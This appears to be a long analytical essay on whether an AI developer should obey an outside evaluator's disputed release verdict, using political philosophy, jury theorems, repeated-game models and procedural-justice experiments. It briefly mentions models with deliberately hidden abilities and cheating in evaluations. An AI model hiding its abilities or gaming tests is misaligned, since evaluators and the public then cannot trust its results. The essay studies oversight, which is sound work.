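Estlund calls his own position epistemic proceduralism, where "epistemic" means to do with knowledge. It holds that a decision binds people because of the procedure that produced it, but only if that procedure tends to get things right. He uses the jury as his model. After a proper trial, neighbours who are sure an acquitted man is guilty may not punish him themselves, and a jailer who is sure a convicted prisoner is innocent may not release him. These duties hold, within limits, even when the jury was wrong. They would not hold if juries decided at random, because people respect verdicts partly for the evidence, cross-examination and deliberation behind them.

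Estlund thinks an outvoted voter may have better grounds for her own opinion than for the majority's, may rationally go on believing that the majority is mistaken, and may still have a moral duty to obey the law it passed. A developer that accepts a verdict it disputes is in the same position.

The procedure has to be better than random, and the best or nearly the best of those that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one imaginable. Someone outside the procedure may know more, and Estlund's answer to that person is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A developer that knows its model best still has to answer this question, and so does an evaluator that is very good at testing.

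An evaluator can be right most of the time and still be no better than random. If 90 of every 100 models are below the threshold, an evaluator that passes every model without testing it will be right 90% of the time. Estlund excludes this kind of accuracy. His example is a basement water alarm, which is no better than random unless it is more likely to sound when there is water than when there isn't. He also distinguishes false alarms from missed problems, and points out that a system can avoid all false alarms by never running a test. Similarly, an evaluator with access to one model in ten may never wrongly stop a release and still miss most of the dangerous models.

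The arguments so far do not explain why a developer that never agreed to outside judgment should obey it. Estlund argues that people can come under an authority if it would have been wrong of them to refuse it. For example, if a neighbour who has lately helped you a great deal needs help clearing a garage, you would be wrong to refuse to work under the neighbour's direction. Estlund sees no reason why a wrongful refusal should free you from the duty. He thinks people would also be wrong to refuse a decent system of criminal courts. By the same reasoning, a developer whose models put strangers at risk may be wrong to refuse every outside judge. But while courts have territories, several private evaluators could claim authority over the same model, so a law or a contract still has to settle whose verdict counts.

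The hardest case for Estlund is a generally reliable body that makes a terrible mistake. He accepts that a flawless democratic procedure could produce a law under which criminals are boiled in oil, and holds that such a law would bind nobody. He offers no general theory of how unjust a law must be before it stops being binding. On his view, a tax that takes more than is just would still be binding if it left the taxpayer enough for a decent life.

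An AI evaluator can make a terrible mistake in either direction. It might clear a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that knows better can still hold the model back, since clearance doesn't require it to release. The evaluator might also block a harmless model, so that the developer loses money and other people lose the model's benefits. In most cases that resembles the unjust tax. It could be far worse if the model would have found a treatment for a disease, but developers could say this about many models. A fast appeal is therefore probably a better safeguard than letting each developer decide when a mistaken verdict is harmful enough to ignore.

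### Adding more evaluators

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that suggests a simple way to make a procedure more accurate, which is to ask several evaluators and follow the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents the theorem for a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

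For *n* voters who are each independently right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five evaluators, the chances that exactly five, four or three are right are 16.8%, 36.0% and 30.9%, which add up to 83.7%.

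This could solve the problem of a developer that knows more than any one evaluator. On Raz's test, a developer that is right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a majority of three such evaluators but has reason to defer to a majority of five.

However, the evaluators must err independently, and keeping them apart does not guarantee that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence or a methodology. Dietrich and List argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that this happens in many expert panels and arguably in every courtroom. AI evaluators may likewise use the same public test tasks, hire people with the same training, or work under the same limits on access.

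Suppose all the evaluators use one set of tasks. The set has a 75% chance of being sound, in which case each evaluator is right 90% of the time, and a 25% chance of being misleading, in which case each is right only 10% of the time. Each evaluator is still right 70% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), but a majority vote is only slightly more accurate than a single evaluator.

| Number of evaluators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared tasks |
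|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 75% |

The last column can never exceed 75%, because adding evaluators does not correct a misleading set of tasks. The developer that is right 80% of the time would now do better to trust its own judgment than any number of these evaluators. Unanimity is also weaker evidence. When three evaluators all agree, they are right about 93% of the time if they are independent, but about 75% of the time if they share the tasks.

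Adding evaluators can even make a verdict less accurate. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that people with a systematic bias can easily do worse than a coin toss. If every evaluator does too little to draw out what models can do, and so recognises only 40% of those over the threshold, a majority of three will recognise about 35%. One evaluator that writes its own tasks may therefore improve the verdict more than several that reuse someone else's.

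There is also a case for choosing one evaluator at random. Estlund considers letting a randomly chosen citizen make each political decision, and concedes that his only real reason to prefer a vote is that it may be more accurate. With shared tasks, a majority of three evaluators is less than four percentage points more accurate than one, and costs roughly three times as much. Random selection would also stop the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

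### Input, output and throughput

Political scientists who study the European Union have a similar debate about procedures and results. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy when its decisions reflect what the people want, and output legitimacy when its decisions solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in a 2013 article. It depends on what happens between input and output, including how competent, open and accountable the decision-makers are, and whether they consult the people affected.

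Output legitimacy is much the same as outcome legitimacy. Procedural legitimacy divides into input legitimacy, which concerns who authorised a rule, and throughput legitimacy, which concerns how well someone applies it. An AI evaluator can do a lot to strengthen its throughput legitimacy by publishing its methods, disclosing its funding and answering the developer's objections. It has little control over input legitimacy, because someone else chose the 20% threshold.

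Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other. Good throughput cannot make up for a lack of either, she argued, but corrupt or secretive throughput can damage both. If she is right, even an excellent test of a model doesn't legitimize a threshold that nobody had the authority to set, and a rigged test would discredit a threshold that a parliament had set.

### Standards for bodies that nobody elected

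Most AI evaluators, like the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, have no electorate. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a standard for such global bodies. They thought the consent of states was too weak a test, since many states are undemocratic, and full justice too strong, since people disagree about what it requires. Under their standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It should also respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives, and follow its own stated aims and procedures. It should give outsiders enough reliable information to criticise what it does and press it to revise its goals.

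Buchanan and Keohane say that people should try to reform a legitimate but flawed institution rather than reject it outright. In their view, people have moral reasons to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to interfere with others who do, and these reasons don't depend on what a particular rule says. They don't require complete obedience, but even the reason not to interfere would count against a developer pressing an evaluator to suppress a result or encouraging rival companies to ignore it.

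The demand for information is hard for AI evaluators to meet because they have reason to keep their test tasks secret. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* mentions a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume the car is bad. An evaluator has a better excuse for secrecy than the seller, because a developer that saw the tasks could train its next model on the answers. The evaluator could remove most of the reason for suspicion by showing the tasks to a trusted third party.

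A theory of health insurance gives a more concrete set of rules. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, in "Limits to Health Care" (1997), asked how an insurer could legitimately refuse to pay for a treatment when reasonable people disagree about how to spend limited money. They set four conditions:

- The insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs within a budget.
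- Patients and doctors can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

An AI evaluator could adopt the first three conditions immediately. The second would stop it from holding a model back for an irrelevant reason, such as the company's rudeness. But Daniels and Sabin designed the conditions for disputes about values, and none of the conditions directly requires accuracy. An evaluator with a useless set of tasks could meet all four for some time, although an appeal would probably reveal the problem if the people hearing it understood testing.

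In later work, Allen Buchanan described legitimacy as a way for people to coordinate on whether to support an institution when they disagree about what it should do. He called this metacoordination. Maffettone and Ulas (2019), in *Legitimacy, metacoordination and context-dependence*, are sympathetic but object that he does not specify who has to coordinate, or in what sense the process is normative. The first gap matters a good deal for AI because if only developers have to agree on which evaluators to support, they may well settle on lenient ones. Including governments and the people at risk would make that less likely, but would also slow agreement.

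### What recent writing on AI adds

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects to treating safety audits and benchmark scores as proof that an AI system's power is acceptable. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which a system can lack however well it performs. The main example is social media, which gave people far more ways to publish and organise, yet the public increasingly questioned why a few companies should set the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, responded by creating a court-like Oversight Board to review its content decisions. Abiri thinks such a body can help justify how a company uses its power, but not why the company has it.

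Abiri recommends having institutions that the public already recognises make the important rules, explaining those rules in familiar terms, and guaranteeing impartial review. Abiri predicts that this will make people more willing to accept decisions, based partly on Tom Tyler's research into perceived fairness. The argument is about the public, but part of it applies to private evaluators such as METR. A good complaints process can make METR's work fairer to developers, though it does not give METR a public mandate.

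*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades AI governance arrangements from "strong" to "failing" and treats legitimacy and accountability as separate dimensions. An arrangement fails on legitimacy if private actors exercise something like government authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Accurate testing would not change that. A private evaluator with an effective veto over releases but no legal mandate would presumably fail, and so would a developer that decides alone how much risk the public must bear. The developer therefore cannot cite the evaluator's lack of a mandate as a reason to judge itself. A law that delegates the decision to an IVO would give it some democratic authority, although the scale counts delegation to non-democratic actors as a strain on legitimacy.

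In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of an outcome, a procedure and a structure, where structure concerns who sets a system's objectives and who has a voice in its development. A hiring system might recommend applicants from each group at the same rate, even though applicants have no way to correct mistakes and disabled people were excluded from its design. Ahn concludes that none of the three can replace the others. The conceptual argument is plausible, but the paper presents no data, so it cannot show which of the three most increases acceptance.

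### What the developer should do at 26% and 14%

In the 20% case, a pure proceduralist would tell the developer to hold the model back if the evaluator was impartial, considered the objections and gave reasons. This advice is easy to follow, but it gives the developer no grounds to object that a fair evaluator is bad at testing.

A correctness theorist would tell the developer to hold the model back if the true attack success rate is above 20%. The developer believes it isn't, so it releases the model. If a patient attacker would succeed 25% of the time, the developer has defied a binding verdict and may learn that it was wrong only after someone has been hurt.

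Estlund's position supports holding the model back while still believing the 14% figure and saying so publicly. This is the best of the three answers, but it depends on the evaluator's procedure being better than random and at least close to the best that reasonable people could accept. The developer may object that AI evaluators have almost no track record, but juries don't have much of one either, since nobody has an independent list of the guilty to check their verdicts against. People trust juries largely because of how trials handle evidence. An evaluator can make a similar case by showing how it chose its tasks and who checked the scores. Unlike a jury, it can also practise on models in which someone has deliberately hidden an ability, and report how often it finds it.

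Fairness and accuracy are hard to separate in such a procedure. Letting the developer comment on a draft verdict is fair to them, and it is also a good way to catch scoring errors, such as the two among the 26 successes.

If the developer's real complaint is about the threshold, the merit of that complaint depends on who chose the threshold. A developer that wrote the 20% threshold into its own safety policy has little basis for complaining that nobody consulted it.

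## Formal models of why a company would keep accepting adverse verdicts

A developer that cares only about profit may still benefit from holding back a model it believes is safe, because defying the evaluator could cost it more in the long run. Economists have worked out when this is true of merchants and governments, and much of their reasoning carries over to AI companies. This reasoning would matter less if honest parties always came to agree after hearing each other out, because a developer that kept disputing a verdict would then have to be irrational or insincere.

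### Why honest parties can go on disagreeing

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that honest parties must agree under certain assumptions. Suppose two people have the same priors, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. They then learn different things, and each arrives at a new probability for some event, called a posterior. If their posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

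To prove this, let P be everything that is common knowledge between the two. P includes the fact that the first person's posterior is *q*₁, so given P, her posterior is *q*₁ whatever she has privately learned. Averaging over all the things she might have learned gives *q*₁ as the probability of the event given P alone. The same reasoning about the second person shows that this probability is also *q*₂, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

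Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people initially consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one sees heads and the other tails, the first puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses without knowing how many the other had made, one exchange might not be enough, but they could keep exchanging revised figures until they agreed. Cowen and Hanson, quoted by Econlib, explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

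A developer and an evaluator could in principle do the same with their probabilities that a model is over the threshold. But Aumann notes that telling each other their posteriors makes them common knowledge only if the two people "trust each other". A developer with a launch date has a reason to understate its worries, and an evaluator that wants to look tough has a reason to overstate its own. Even if each knows the other's posterior, they may still disagree. In one of Aumann's examples, one person's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, and both know this, but they still differ because the second is not sure that the first knows the second's posterior.

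Aumann also had doubts about common priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who had always had the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, but he didn't think it settled the matter, because each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant. A company could do the same with a bad test result.

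Under the standard theorems, enough shared evidence brings people with different priors to agreement, provided they know how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that very slight uncertainty about that relation can leave them disagreeing even with unlimited data.

Their main example works for a disputed test. Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 1/3 that its model is dangerous and the evaluator with 2/3. Both see the results of endless test runs, each of which comes out "dangerous" or "safe". The evaluator is almost sure that the test is right about 80% of the time, and the developer is almost sure that it is right about 70% of the time. Each allows a tiny chance that the results mean nothing. (The priors come from the paper, and the 80% and 70% are invented.)

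If 80% of the runs come out "dangerous", the evaluator becomes almost certain that the model is dangerous. The developer expected a working test to give about 70% or about 30%, so it concludes that the test doesn't work and keeps its probability of danger at 1/3. If 70% come out "dangerous", the developer becomes almost certain of the danger, and the evaluator stays at 2/3. Whatever the long-run percentage, their probabilities end up at least about 1/3 apart.

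Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Similarly, if a test flags every model, a developer can infer that the test may be faulty.

Such disagreement is possible but not inevitable. It depends on how much probability people give to surprising results, and the two sides' beliefs may stay close for a long time before they separate. Still, the example fits disputes about AI testing well. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating, and more attempts would not have shown which way of counting was right. A developer and an evaluator could reduce the problem, though they are unlikely to remove it, by agreeing beforehand what each result would mean and by trying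 the test on models whose abilities they both already know. Since a self-serving developer will raise the same doubts as an honest one, it is safer to design oversight for developers that stay unconvinced.

### A repeated game with invented numbers

The following game illustrates why a developer might comply with a verdict it disputes. In each period, an evaluator rules on the developer's new model. Complying with an adverse verdict costs the developer *c*, mostly in lost sales. The oversight arrangement continues until the developer refuses to comply, and then it ends for good.

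The developer gains *B* per period from the arrangement, after subtracting the cost of adverse verdicts it thinks are right. For example, customers may trust a model more when an outsider has checked it, or rivals may hold back dangerous models of their own. The developer also expects some adverse verdicts to be wrong. If it expects a wrong one in a share *e* of periods, and each costs it *C*, its net gain per period is *b* = *B* − *eC*.

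The developer values a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now. The fraction is low if the developer is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last. Future gains are then worth δ*b* + δ²*b* + δ³*b* and so on, which adds up to δ*b*/(1 − δ). The developer complies if

*c* ≤ δ*b*/(1 − δ).

Suppose that *B* is 14 and *C* is 40, and that the developer has just received an adverse verdict that would cost it 40.

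| Expected error rate *e* | Weight on next period δ | Net gain per period *b* | Highest cost accepted | Verdict costing 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 90 | Complies |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 18 | Refuses |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | Refuses |

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the developer stops accepting a verdict that costs it 40 once it expects wrongly adverse verdicts in more than about 24% of periods. If it expects them in 10% of periods (*e* = 0.1), it stops once δ falls below 0.8.

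The inequality has no term for whether the present verdict is correct. The developer can be certain that the evaluator has made a mistake and still comply, because it accepts the loss to keep an arrangement it expects to be worth having. The mistake matters only if it makes the developer expect more mistakes.

The effect of a disputed verdict depends on the length of the evaluator's record. Suppose the estimate of 10% comes from 20 past periods, in two of which the developer thought the verdict wrongly adverse. A third such verdict raises the estimate to 3 in 21, or about 14%, and lowers the limit from 90 to about 75. The developer would accept three disputed verdicts in a row, each costing 40, but not a fourth. If the estimate came from only ten periods with one such verdict, the developer would refuse the second new one. New evaluators, which include nearly all of those now testing AI,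 can therefore issue few disputed verdicts before a developer stops accepting them.

A fair procedure has no value of its own in this game, but it can help indirectly. Hearing the developer before ruling may catch mistakes and so lower *e*. A quick appeal may lower *C* by getting a wrongly blocked model back on sale sooner. If the appeal halved *C* to 20, a developer that expected errors 30% of the time would have a limit of 72 instead of 18. So a company that cared only about money would still want a hearing and an appeal, but it would gain nothing from a courteous hearing that never changed a verdict.

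### What a race does to compliance

A race between developers tends to lower δ, since a company that expects the next model to determine who wins the market cares less about what happens afterwards. It also raises *c*, because a month's delay hurts the company more when a rival is a month behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), who showed that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety.

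*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing by both is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm could gain by changing course alone. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing (holding development to a safer speed) are both equilibria, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

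Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide the abilities of their internal models, because a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival responds. Their model does not include an evaluator, but one with access to internal models could expose the lead sooner. Each developer would then have a selfish reason to want its rivals under oversight, which would raise *B*.

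Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player ahead faster, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In later exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, being further ahead made an unsafe choice significantly less likely in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

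Participants in a short game differ greatly from AI companies, and nobody issued verdicts on their choices. But if companies also copy their rivals' unsafe choices, one developer's refusal to accept a verdict could lead others to refuse.

A legal penalty can make up for a low δ. If the developer is also sure to be fined *F* for refusing, it complies when *c* ≤ *F* + δ*b*/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.5 and *e* at 0.1, a fine of 30 is just enough to make it accept a verdict that costs 40. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between AI users and developers, similarly describes unsafe strategies as persisting or even dominating when enforcement is weak.

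### Judges and courts that cannot enforce their rulings

The game assumes that refusal ends the arrangement, but somebody has to end it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how this could have worked for medieval merchants, whose private judges had little power over a trader who had left town.

In the model, no two merchants meet twice, so a victim of cheating cannot retaliate. But before trading, a merchant can pay a judge to find out whether the new partner has an unpaid judgment. Nobody will deal honestly with a merchant who has one. A merchant who loses a case therefore pays the judgment if doing so costs no more than (1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ), where 1 is the profit from an honest trade and *Q* is the judge's fee for information. This is the same inequality as the developer's, with 1 − *Q* in place of *b*.

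In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding numerical example, the fee is a third of the profit from an honest trade. Cheating earns seven times that profit, and paying the resulting judgment costs six times as much as the profit. With δ at 0.9, the limit is 2/3 × 9, or 6, so paying is only just worthwhile. They note that judges at the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the 12th and 13th centuries, had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs.

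The judge mainly contributes a record that strangers can check. A public list of verdicts that AI developers have defied could serve the same purpose, but only if customers, insurers or governments consulted it and treated the listed developers worse.

The basic model assumes that judges are honest and never wrong, so a merchant who loses has cheated and knows it. The model supports the idea that a company will pay to protect future business, but does not show how many mistaken verdicts it will tolerate. In an extension, a judge threatens to report a false debt unless a merchant pays a bribe. The merchant can rationally refuse, because paying once invites further demands and a judge who carries out the threat only loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues expected more trouble from merchants who bribe a judge to hide a real debt. This problem resembles the familiar worry about auditors whose clients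 pay them.

The history behind the model is also in dispute. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. A review by the International Center for Law & Economics mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant, the merchants' supposed common code, existed as a legal code. The model's mathematics is unaffected, but the fairs are poor evidence that private judges can enforce contracts without a state.

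International courts are a better-documented case. *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law* (Carrubba and Gabel, 2013) presents a version of a model that Carrubba published in 2005. In the model, several governments agree to follow common rules, such as keeping trade barriers low. Each gains when the others comply, but its own burden from complying varies from one period to the next, and only that government knows how large the burden is. A court can rule against a government but cannot force it to comply.

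A government that loses a case obeys the ruling if other governments would otherwise punish it by breaking the rules themselves, and if obeying would hurt it less than the punishment. The other governments learn from the case whether compliance would do the group more harm than good, partly from the briefs that governments file and partly from how hard the defendant fights. If it would, they don't punish the defendant for disobeying. The court therefore has influence only when the other governments want its ruling obeyed, but it doesn't need to be seen as legitimate.

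Carrubba and Gabel report that data on the EU's Court of Justice from 1959 to 2000 fit this account, because the court's rulings had more effect when more governments supported them. But governments may be more willing to support legally sound rulings, so the pattern could partly reflect the quality of the rulings.

Excusing a defendant from a verdict when compliance would be very burdensome can keep a trade agreement from collapsing, but doing the same in AI would be riskier. The governments in the model consider only harms and benefits to one another. In AI, developers and their customers could agree to excuse a company from an expensive verdict while people outside the group faced the danger.

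The model also gives a reason to distrust high compliance rates. Carrubba and Gabel imagine a government that breaks the rules 90 times out of 100 and would obey an adverse ruling in only five of those cases. Potential plaintiffs foresee most of the defiance and bring just ten cases. The court avoids most of the remaining defiance by ruling against the government in only six of them. The government obeys five of the six rulings, yet it has got away with nearly all its violations. An AI evaluator that avoided verdicts it expected developers to defy could have an equally high compliance rate.

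### What the models leave out

These models leave out moral reasons. A developer that has consented to an evaluator's authority may have a duty to comply even when a verdict costs more than the limit, and some managers would act on that duty.

These models also represent a company as a single decision-maker. If the safety staff put the error rate at 0.1 and the sales staff put it at 0.3, the company's response to a verdict costing 40 depends on whose estimate the chief executive believes. An executive who expects to leave within a year may also give the future less weight than the shareholders would like.

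The model's most serious omission is the possibility that one decision ends the repeated dealings. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in five chance each period that the race and the oversight arrangement will both end before the next. The weight on the next period falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the highest cost it accepts falls from 90 to about 26. If it is sure that the present decision is the last, it accepts no cost at all. Fear of a disaster could restrain it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a developer that disputes the verdict probably doesn't think its AI system will cause one. Repeated dealings are therefore least dependable for the most powerful AI systems, where a wrong decision could do the most harm.

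Even where the models predict compliance, they do not show that the arrangement is a good one. Carrubba and Gabel's *International Courts* (2017) treats how much influence courts have and whether the countries that signed an agreement are better off as separate questions. In the invented game, a developer that expected no mistaken verdicts would still refuse any verdict costing more than 126, however dangerous its AI model was. An evaluator that never issued a costly verdict would have no trouble with compliance, but it would do little for the people at risk, because the inequality does not include their losses.

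## Experiments on whether fair procedures make losers accept decisions

In the repeated game, a hearing that never changes a verdict has no value to the developer. People often value such a hearing anyway, and psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s to measure how much. Most of these experiments asked people how fair a decision was or how satisfied they were with it. Fewer asked whether people would accept the decision, and even fewer observed what people did afterward.

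### Trials with and without an advocate

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research with experiments they collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They compared adversary trials, in which each side has a representative who presents its evidence, with inquisitorial trials, in which someone working for the court gathers the evidence. An AI evaluator that designs the tests, runs them and rules on the results is much like an inquisitorial court.

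In one experiment, students were accused of business espionage in a made-up case. Thibaut and Walker led some to believe they were guilty and some to believe they were innocent, and told the others nothing either way. Each student then went through one kind of trial and heard a verdict. In their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book, Diamond and Zeisel report that both the accused and the observers favoured the adversary trial. Students in England, France and Germany also preferred it when they could choose among several procedures, although judges in continental Europe do most of the questioning themselves.

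Another experiment tested three features of the adversary trial separately: having two lawyers, having each lawyer work for a client, and letting the client pick the lawyer. Each feature added equally to the satisfaction of the people on trial. Observers cared only about having two lawyers. If AI disputes work the same way, a second evaluator might reassure the public, but the developer would also want its own expert to argue for the 14%.

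Thibaut and Walker also tested whether the procedure changed the verdict. They biased some of the people acting as judges by reading them a series of cases in which the conduct had mostly been unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 statements about a new case, half suggesting the conduct was lawful and half suggesting it was unlawful. The bias affected verdicts less when two opposed presenters delivered the statements than when one person delivered them all. An evaluator that has just found five dangerous models may expect the sixth to be dangerous too, so letting the developer argue its case could improve the verdict as well as how the developer feels about it.

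However, advocates working for a client presented a more biased selection of the facts than those working for the court. By 1978, Thibaut and Walker were arguing that inquisitorial procedures suit disputes about truth and adversary procedures suit conflicts of interest. On that view, a neutral investigator would count the successful tasks, and opposing advocates would argue over where to set the threshold. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of three decades of this research, MacCoun (2005) doubts that the distinction holds up in practice. The 20% case suggests why, since how hard to coax the model depends partly on what real attackers do, which is a matter of fact, and partly on how much risk the public should bear.

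Diamond and Zeisel mainly objected that the inquisitor in the experiments was sometimes a caricature. Real continental courts also have opposing lawyers, and American judges sometimes take control of the questioning. Results that favor adversarial trials over an extreme inquisitorial version don't show that American courts are better than French ones, or that an AI evaluator needs to work like a courtroom.

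A later experiment comes closer to the position of a developer that is sure it is right. Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980), in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts of Interest*, led 111 male undergraduates to believe that they faced a charge of wrongdoing that they knew was false. After an adversary or a nonadversary trial, each learned that he had been found innocent or guilty. The students rated the verdict as fairer, more satisfying and more accurate after an adversary trial. This seems to include the students found guilty, who knew the verdict was wrong, because the experiment mostly found no sign that the effect of the trial depended on the verdict.

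### Why people want a say

Thibaut and Walker thought that people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this with students working on a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

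This suggests that even inviting comments on a finished report might make an evaluator look fairer. But a goal in a student task matters little, and a company that has just lost a product launch may find a late invitation to comment insulting. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) also found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. If so, an evaluator that hears objections should make clear how likely they are to change anything.

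The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind proposed that people also care about procedures because they learn from them where they stand in a group. People depend on groups that could exploit or exclude them, so they watch how those in charge behave. They take a chance to speak as a sign that their views count, neutrality as a sign that nobody is favored, and respect as a sign that they are full members. Tyler and Meares (2014) write that people learn how legal authorities see them from how those authorities treat them.

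MacCoun reports several results that fit this account. Fair treatment affects people more when they identify with the group the authority represents, and less when they identify strongly with a subgroup but only weakly with the wider group. A developer's safety researchers may see an outside evaluator as a colleague, while its sales staff may see it as an obstacle. The theory predicts that a respectful hearing will do more to win over the researchers, who may not be the people who decide on the release.

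People judge a procedure's fairness by the quality of its decisions as well as by how politely they are treated. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* found seven influences on whether people thought legal authorities had acted fairly: honesty, ethical conduct, lack of bias, effort to be fair, opportunities to be represented, the quality of the decisions and the chance to correct errors. Someone who calls an evaluator's procedure fair may therefore partly mean that its verdicts are usually right, which makes it hard to measure the effects of procedure and accuracy separately.

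### Fairness matters most to those who lose

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples. A fair procedure usually made more difference to people who did badly out of a decision than to people who did well. Doing badly also upset people more when the procedure was unfair. The worst reactions came from people who got a bad result through an unfair procedure.

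In one of the reviewed experiments, 102 students did clerical work and some received less pay than they had earned. The experimenter varied whether the pay had a valid basis and how considerately to explain it, then measured how much money the students stole. Students who received unfair pay in an unfair way stole the most. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the students acted on their resentment.

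Another study in the review surveyed 106 experts who had submitted their own technical work to the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and been either rejected or invited to revise. How fair they thought the result was depended more on the quality of the editor's explanation if they had been rejected than if they had been invited to revise. That is encouraging for an evaluator that explains its reasons carefully. However, the study did not assign explanations at random, so authors who thought a rejection unjust may have judged the explanation more harshly. A rejected author also cannot publish in the journal anyway, whereas a developer can sometimes release a model despite a verdict against it.

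Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against averaging the results in a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things. Their review therefore shows the direction of the pattern but not its size. They also list several studies that found no such pattern and a few that found the reverse.

They discuss four explanations for the usual pattern, one of which is self-interest. A person who loses today can expect to do better later if the procedure is fair, so today's loss matters less. The developer in the repeated game reasons similarly. Another explanation is that people can more easily imagine having won after losing under an unfair procedure than under a fair one.

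A fair procedure can also make losing more painful in one respect. *High procedural fairness*, a set of four studies by Brockner and others, found that fair treatment increases the outcome's effect on people's opinion of themselves, because they are less able to blame the procedure. A safety team that loses after a fair hearing has to consider that its own tests may have been poor. It might improve them, or it might try harder to find a flaw in the evaluator's tests.

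### People who already know the right answer

In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) argued that procedure loses most of its influence when people have a "moral mandate", a strong moral conviction that a particular result is required. They first surveyed 61 students, who strongly agreed that justice requires courts to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

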